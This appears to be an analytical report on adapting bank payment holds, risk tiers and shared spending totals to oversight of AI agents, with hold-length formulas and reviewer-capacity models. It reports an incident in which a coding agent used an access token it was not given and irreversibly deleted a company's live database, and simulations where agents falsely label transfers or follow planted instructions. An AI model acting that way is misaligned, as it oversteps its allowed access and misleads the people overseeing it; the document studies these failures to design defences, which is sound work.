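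Departure from the task is probably the most promising signal, because an agent usually has written instructions to check its actions against, while a bank has to guess a customer's intentions from past payments. When Anthropic graded flagged sessions for harm, it also graded how explicitly the user had asked for each action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

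Instructions rarely cover every step, and an agent tracing a software fault may have good reason to open a system that nobody mentioned. Past behaviour can help in judging whether such a step is normal. Thousands of copies of an agent can build up a shared record within days, much faster than one bank customer can. But a new model or changed instructions can alter the behaviour of every copy at once, and the old record may then be misleading.

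### Permission levels in agent products

Agent products already sort actions into tiers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users grew tired of this and stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

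Since August 2026 most new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used an automatic classifier instead. It reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. It also checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted repository, much as a bank looks up a payee. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic review mode too.

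Exemptions cause trouble for AI agents, as they did at South Korea's crypto exchanges. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands skip approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. The automatic mode ignores the broadest rules. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, also limits exemptions. According to IMDA, approval to edit files lasts for one session, a new outside tool server must pass a check on first use, and a suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has exempted similar ones.

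Singapore published the first version of its agentic AI framework in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). In the May version, IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also require approval for other actions, such as purchases above a certain amount.

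In one of IMDA's case studies, the business software company Dayos applied these ideas by scoring each type of IT request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and an auditor later checks a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos considers password resets fully reversible, but Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in their second-highest class. The higher class seems right if an intruder might have made the request, since nobody can retrieve data that the intruder has already copied.

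Actions by agents that operate a web browser are harder to sort into risk tiers because almost all of them are clicks or keystrokes. A click might open a menu or submit a tax return, so the risk check has to take the page's content into account. For the most sensitive steps, IMDA suggests letting the user take over, for example to type a password.

### Limits on what agents can pay

Purchases are the agent actions most like ordinary payments, and the standards for them draw heavily on banking. Under AP2, the user signs a mandate, a digital authorisation that merchants and payment companies can verify. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase on a screen run by ordinary software, since the agent might describe it wrongly. If the user is away, they sign conditions in advance, for example that the agent may buy a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100.

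AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a user can set, including a range for each payment, a list of allowed payees, a limit on how often the agent can pay and a total budget. The budget works like a rolling total. The payments company Dakota requires a combined limit on payments to all payees before anyone can add a payee to an agent's list. Otherwise each new payee would bring a new budget, which is also the weakness of a bank's per-payee totals.

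Mastercard has released a similar system, Verifiable Intent, as an open specification. When an agent buys something in the user's absence, the system gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that Mastercard also registers and authenticates agents before they can pay. Authentication establishes who is paying, but an authenticated agent can still buy the wrong thing. Visa had connected its own agent payments to ChatGPT by June 2026, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog.

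Banks' existing holds would catch few of an agent's mistakes. British banks' power to delay payments does not cover cards, which the first version of AP2 supports. It is also limited to suspected fraud, which excludes simple errors such as an agent ordering 100 printers instead of ten.

### Approval without a timer

Claude Code's classifier, CodeBuddy's permissions, Dayos's tiers and AP2's mandates determine whether an action can go ahead and who must approve it. None of them lengthens a delay as risk rises. AP2 comes closest, with a condition that sets the earliest and latest dates for a payment, but the user chooses these dates in advance and they do not depend on the risk of the purchase.

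An approval request is in effect a hold with no fixed length, since the action waits until someone answers. This is safer than a bank's usual hold, which lets the payment through if nobody responds. IMDA recommends refusing an action when nobody is available to approve it, and India's November draft applies the same rule when a trusted person does not reply. But an open-ended hold can also stop an agent all night over a harmless action.

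A timed hold that ends in release would suit actions whose risk is too high to ignore but too low to justify waiting for a person. The hold makes sense only if something useful happens during it, such as a slower automatic check or a trial run on a copy of the data. AP2 would need some adjustment to allow long holds, because it recommends that a mandate signed in advance last no longer than the task requires. The mandate in AP2's example expires after an hour, so a merchant that waited a day to present it would find it invalid.

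### Objections to copying the banks

One objection is that bank customers mostly make mistakes separately, while many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. A fault that affects one action in 10,000 on average might affect none for a month and then hundreds within an hour, overwhelming the reviewers. If the automatic check uses the same model, it may miss all the faulty actions. Mistakes can also spread, as in IMDA's example, where an agent invents an inventory figure and later steps order the wrong amount of stock as a result.

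However, shared errors make a hold more valuable, because one objection can stop them all. Suppose 20 copies of an agent are about to make the same mistaken deletion, and each has its own reviewer with a 13.6% chance of noticing the mistake. If every deletion runs as soon as its reviewer approves it, about 17 go through. If all 20 wait until every reviewer has answered, and one objection stops the whole group, there is a 95% chance that none goes through. Banks get the same benefit when one victim's report leads them to freeze a mule account that others have paid. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice independently and that the system recognises the deletions as similar. A mistake that looks normal to every reviewer would still get through.

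The lack of fraud labels is a good reason not to copy banks' statistical models yet. But banks used fixed rules long before they had such models, and China's 24-hour delay needed no labels. A company can also run the same task hundreds of times on a copy of its systems and record the damage its agents do, an experiment a bank cannot run on its customers. These results go out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI released a new version of Codex's automatic review shortly before Anthropic published its comparison, and that update might already have changed the outcome.

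The most serious objection is that people reviewing an agent's requests often approve dangerous ones. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, but most requests are harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

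Asking people for approval less often would help, but not enough. Testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the classifier missed.

Better approval requests may help more. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although they may also disagree with plans more often. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A low overrule rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is reliable. To find out which, a company should also plant an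 occasional dangerous request, as Anthropic did.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people may take more care with systems they are responsible for. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

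## A worked hold schedule for an AI agent

Suppose a firm with 20 employees uses an AI agent to edit shared files, send email, pay suppliers, delete data and publish pages on the firm's website. The office manager gets a notice of each action on hold and can stop it, though she has other work to do. If she does nothing, most actions go ahead when the hold ends, as held payments do at a bank.

Every number about this firm is an assumption. Another firm could use the same method and see which assumptions are worth replacing with measurements, but it should not copy the hold lengths.

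### Eight actions and four tiers

The formula is the one derived earlier for payments:

t* = (1/λ) ln[pLrλ / ((1 − p)c)]

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the hourly cost of delaying a good action. The other two inputs depend more on the manager than on the action, so they are the same for every action. She recognises half of the wrong actions (r = 0.5) and gets to each notice in half an hour on average (λ = 2 per hour).

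With these values, rλ equals 1, and the best hold is half the natural logarithm of pL/((1 − p)c). For a £3,000 payment to a new supplier, the expected loss is £60 and an hour's delay costs £1.96. The ratio is about 31 and its logarithm is 3.4, so the best hold is 1.7 hours.

| Action | p (assumed) | L (assumed) | c per hour (assumed) | Best hold | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has saved versions | 2% | £20 | £2 | None | Immediate |
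| Email a colleague | 1% | £50 | £2 | None | Immediate |
| Pay a known supplier £150 | 0.2% | £150 | £2 | None | Immediate |
| Email a customer | 1% | £500 | £2 | 28 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Publish a web page | 2% | £2,000 | £2 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Pay a new supplier £3,000 | 2% | £3,000 | £2 | 1.7 hours | 2 hours |
| Accept a contract by email | 2% | £50,000 | £5 | 2.7 hours | Approval |
| Delete a live database | 10% | £200,000 | £2 | 4.7 hours | Approval |

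In the approval tier, the agent does not act until the manager agrees, and the request lapses if she has not answered by the end of the next working day. The formula would release a database deletion after 4.7 hours, but the expected loss would still be about £10,000 then, because she misses half of the wrong actions however long she has. A better check, such as asking the person who looks after the database, might reduce that loss.

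The timed holds run only during office hours, on the assumption that few customers or suppliers mind waiting overnight.

### Which guesses matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for the £3,000 payment. The saving is the fall in expected cost compared with no hold.

| Input | Assumed value | Range tried | Best hold | Saving per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2% | 0.2% to 20% | 0.6 to 3.0 hours | £0.90 to £294 |
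| r | 0.5 | 0.14 to 0.76 | 1.1 to 1.9 hours | £5 to £41 |
| λ | 2 per hour | 4 to 0.5 per hour | 1.0 to 4.1 hours | £27 to £18 |
| c | £2 | £10 to £0.50 | 0.9 to 2.4 hours | £16 to £29 |

The length of the hold depends most on λ. Getting p, r or c wrong by a factor of two changes it by about 20 minutes, but halving λ adds an hour. The value of the hold depends much more on p and r. L has almost the same effect as p. The firm knows L for a payment, but has to guess it for an email or a deletion.

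The range for r comes from two experiments. The low end is the 14% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers rejected. The high end comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, while those who saw a notice of the combined effect of the action and the agent's earlier steps rejected 76%.

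An office manager would probably do worse than these volunteers, who knew they were there to judge requests and saw unsafe ones half the time. Much of the improvement also came from having more information. Volunteers who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps rejected 67.5% of unsafe requests, and the remaining gap between that and the fuller notice's result could be chance. The fuller notice also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and the share of good requests wrongly rejected from 8% to 14%.

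Even so, improving the notice looks more useful than lengthening the hold. Raising r from 0.45 to 0.76 would increase the saving on each £3,000 payment from £23 to £41 but lengthen the best hold by only a quarter of an hour.

### Thirty payments of £150

Suppose the agent sends 30 payments of £150 to one new supplier, £4,500 in all. If the firm assesses each payment separately, it holds none of them. At a 2% risk, the best hold for £150 is 13 minutes and saves 10p, and rounding it up to 30 minutes would cost slightly more than no hold.

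A rolling total, like the one Singapore's banks use, changes this. The firm adds up everything the agent has sent to the supplier and uses that sum as L. With these inputs, a 30-minute hold becomes worthwhile when the total passes about £155, and a two-hour hold when it passes about £840. The firm might round these to £200 and £800. The first payment then goes at once, and the second to fifth wait for 30 minutes. The sixth, which brings the total to £900, waits for two hours, as do the rest.

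If all 30 arrive within a few minutes, the sixth payment should also lengthen the hold on the four before it. Otherwise those four payments, worth £600, leave after half an hour, when there is still a 37% chance that the manager has not looked. She should see one notice for 29 payments worth £4,350, since 29 separate notices would hide the pattern and fill her queue.

A two-hour hold on the whole £4,500 saves about £40, while 30 separate holds save at most £3 in total. This assumes the delay costs £2 an hour in total, because one supplier is waiting for one sum. If the payments were wages for 30 people and each delay cost £2 an hour, holding them together would raise the loss and the cost of delay by the same factor, so the best hold would still be 13 minutes.

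A 24-hour window would miss an agent that sends £150 a day for 30 days, so the total paid to a new supplier should keep accumulating until someone has checked the supplier's details against an invoice or a contract.

### Steps and sub-agents

A fraudster splits payments to stay under a limit, but an agent may split them just because the invoice has 30 lines or the payment tool accepts one line at a time. It may also hand parts of the job to sub-agents, which it starts and instructs. If ten sub-agents make three payments each, and each sub-agent's payments total £450, a limit of £500 per agent never takes effect.

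*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at the same time. Every order was within its own limit, but the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

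A shared total kept every run within the limit when agents labeled orders honestly. Each order added its probable loss after any refund to the total, so splitting an order did not reduce the amount added. The company lost business because the total blocked 86% of the orders that followed the price alert, and ordinary purchases then had to wait until the budget renewed. When agents falsely labeled final transfers as refundable, the company exceeded its limit in 77% of runs.

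The simulation assumes that agents react alike, and Mohammadi found some support for this in records of earlier agent tests. When agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, 84% of them on average took the same outside action.

The office agent needs at least three totals, because each misses something that another catches.

| Total kept for | What the firm adds up | Example it catches |
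|---|---|---|
| The firm | Money sent by all its agents | 30 payments to 30 new suppliers |
| One recipient | Money and files sent to that recipient | 30 payments to one new supplier |
| One resource | Records changed or deleted | 400 deletions by ten sub-agents |

If an agent serves several firms or several employees, each needs a separate total. Otherwise one customer's work can use up another's allowance.

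Adding sub-agents must not add new allowances. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a design that sets limits at the start of a task, such as the number of irreversible effects and the total amount its actions can affect. These limits can be lowered but not raised as work passes from the user to an agent, a sub-agent and a tool, and software outside the agents keeps count. The sub-agents also have to share one allowance, because otherwise ten of them could each use the full amount.

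A limit on the number of actions is easier to set than a limit on losses. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) groups similar tasks and records how many calls to outside tools each one needed in the past. It sets the limit at the 95th percentile, so about one normal task in 20 exceeds it. When an agent goes over the limit, the system holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the limit by half. With a starting limit of ten, it would interrupt the 30 payments at the 11th, 16th and 23rd.

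In the hardest of the four tests, the full system cut the success rate of attacks through planted instructions from 38.7% to 16.5%. But it relies on the agent rather than a person to reconsider, and an agent that has misread an invoice may well give the same answer three times. Its totals also cover only a single task, so they would not add up payments spread over several tasks.

Some harm does not show up in any total. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary figures. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the agent is sending only one file. Hossain and colleagues propose recording which data the agent used to build each file. Software that did this detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of test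 runs in which one agent acted unsafely fell from 43% to 5%.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

A limit on spending or on the number of actions won't stop a single destructive command that costs little to run. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder describes the incident in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command to the company's hosting provider, Railway. Nine seconds later, the database and the backups stored with it were gone.

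The office schedule would put this command in the approval tier if the software recognised it, which is far from certain. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, but if the tier had depended on the agent's description, the command might have passed as a harmless edit. The agent also used a token that nobody had given it for the task, so it could have bypassed a hold built into its usual tools. Railway was in a better position to apply the hold, because its systems carry out every deletion, whoever requests it.

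Railway already had a suitable hold, but it didn't cover the direct command the agent used. Deletions through Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, while deletions by direct command were immediate, according to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Another customer had lost data through the same gap 11 days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the delay applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to direct commands and recovered the company's data.

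Nobody can know whether Crane or a colleague would have read an approval request that Friday afternoon, or refused it. But Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to review the request.

An approval request depends on someone reading a notice about something that has not happened yet. With its delay, Railway instead makes the data unavailable at once but keeps it for 48 hours, so people can notice a mistake when the service breaks. This increases r and λ and reduces L. If a mistaken deletion cost the office firm only £2,000 in lost working time, the best hold before the deletion would be 2.4 hours, and the action could move from the approval tier to the two-hour tier.

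The right delay after a deletion depends on how often people use the data. Car rental firms notice missing bookings almost immediately. If the owner of an old archive takes 30 days on average to notice a deletion, a 48-hour delay catches only about 6% of mistakes.

The incident also shows how easily a firm could underestimate L, because most of the harm fell on other businesses. On Saturday morning, PocketOS's customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

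### An email that sealed a $1.7 million deal

An email can commit a firm just as easily. On 3 March 2025, a manager at the sports streaming company DAZN emailed Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, to accept its offer of $1.7 million for rights to show football's Club World Cup in South Korea. The manager added that DAZN would start drafting the contract. The next afternoon, DAZN told Coupang that someone else had offered $3.5 million.

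In *DAZN Limited v Coupang Corp*, DAZN argued that the parties had not meant to be bound until they signed a formal contract. The Court of Appeal in London disagreed, in a judgment by Popplewell (2025). It held that the emails, read together with the messages and calls around them, were enough to bind the parties.

People wrote these emails, but an office agent could send a similar one in seconds. If the firm sorted emails only by recipient, the agent's email would go out after 30 minutes, like any other message to a customer. Searching for the word "accept" would help a little, but the same sentence could accept a lunch invitation. The software has to read the whole exchange, as the court did.

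However, a hold would probably not have saved DAZN. A director of its parent company had told the manager to confirm the deal, so a reviewer would have approved the email. A timed hold would have ended before the better offer arrived about a day later, because the formula gives less than five hours even if L is the $1.8 million difference between the offers. The acceptance was not a mistake when DAZN sent it, and a hold can stop a mistake only if someone can recognise it before the hold ends.

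An easier precaution is to reduce what the email commits the firm to. According to the judgment, businesses can use standard wording such as "subject to contract" to make clear that they are not yet bound. The firm could have its software add those words to every message the agent sends in a negotiation, and require approval to remove them.

### How too many holds slow every review

So far λ has been fixed at 2 per hour, but it depends on how many actions are waiting. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, treats requests for review as a queue. In the simplest case, one reviewer handles requests that arrive at random, and the average time from notice to decision, in hours, is 1 / (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour).

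Suppose the manager can fit four reviews an hour around her other work. If two requests arrive each hour, the average time is half an hour, which gives the λ of 2 used above. The table shows what happens over an eight-hour day as the agent gets busier.

| Actions held per day | Average time to a decision | Wrong actions stopped by a two-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 minutes | 50% |
| 16 | 30 minutes | 49% |
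| 24 | 1 hour | 43% |
| 28 | 2 hours | 32% |
| 30 | 4 hours | 20% |

At 32 a day the queue grows without limit. These figures are rough, because some holds would end before the manager reached them and drop out of the queue. But they show that review slows sharply as she nears capacity. Going from 6 to 16 held actions a day barely changes the wait, but going from 28 to 30 doubles it.

Suppose the 16 actions are ten customer emails, two web pages, three payments to new suppliers and one request for approval. If the agent then starts sending 22 customer emails a day, the total rises to 28. Each 30-minute email hold used to save 59p, but now costs 44p more than it saves because the manager rarely reaches an email in time. The saving from a two-hour hold on a £3,000 payment also falls, from about £26 to £15, even though the payments haven't changed.

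Holding fewer actions would work better than lengthening the holds. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people checking AI-written work and notes that each extra minute on one item delays everything behind it, so a busy reviewer should demand stronger signs of a problem before looking closely. Here the firm could release most customer emails immediately and hold only the three riskiest each day, such as those with attachments to a new recipient. That leaves nine held actions and an average wait of 21 minutes. The manager should also handle approval requests first, whatever order they arrive in.

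Using tiers therefore rations her attention as well as the agent's time. She needs about as long to read an email as a contract, but by the formula, holding the contract saves about 800 times as much.

Load probably lowers r too. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assumed that a reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent all 125 actions for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. An attacker could exploit this decline by hiding one harmful request among dozens of dull ones. With 50 dull actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that referred most routine actions to the reviewer, and never against one that referred about a quarter.

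These results follow from the fatigue that Turan assumed, so the office firm cannot use them to work out how many requests its manager can handle. They do suggest that the firm should set a maximum. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends limiting each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

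The approval tier needs its own rule for when reviewers are too busy to answer. *SARC* requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can review it while it can still be reversed. The office schedule does much the same by letting unanswered requests lapse, but the firm will lose some good contracts when the manager is overloaded.

The approval tier should stay fairly small. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need about four approvals. An office agent may need more, since about half of the sampled actions were software work and the examples of irreversible actions included emails to customers.

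### What the firm should log

The firm can replace most of its guesses within a few months if it records the right facts from the first day.

| Input | What to record |
|---|---|
| p | Whether each action in a random sample turned out to be wrong, including actions that did not wait |
| L | Staff time, refunds and customers' losses for each mistake |
| r | The share of planted mistakes that the manager stops |
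| λ | When each notice appeared, when she opened it and when she decided |
| c | Missed deadlines, complaints and requests for early release |

Each entry should also name the person or firm the agent was serving, the recipient, the resource, and, for a sub-agent, the agent that started it. Without these, the firm cannot compute its totals. Reid and colleagues advise giving every agent a lasting identity tied to a named person who is responsible for it, and never letting agents share login details.

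The samples can be fairly small, because a rough estimate of p is enough to choose a tier. If the firm checks 500 payments to new suppliers and finds ten wrong, the true rate is probably between 1% and 3.6%. The best hold for a £3,000 payment is then between 1.4 and 2.0 hours, all within the same tier. A small firm may take years to make 500 such payments, so it might have to pool records with other firms that use the same agent.

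To measure r, the firm has to plant mistakes, as Anthropic did, and use software to block them even if the manager approves them. If she stops 25 out of 50, r is probably between 0.36 and 0.64. Some of these tests should fall late on busy days, when she is most likely to miss a real mistake.

The log should also record the agent's model and instructions. Whenever either one changes, the firm could go back to its original, more cautious guesses until it has checked a new sample.
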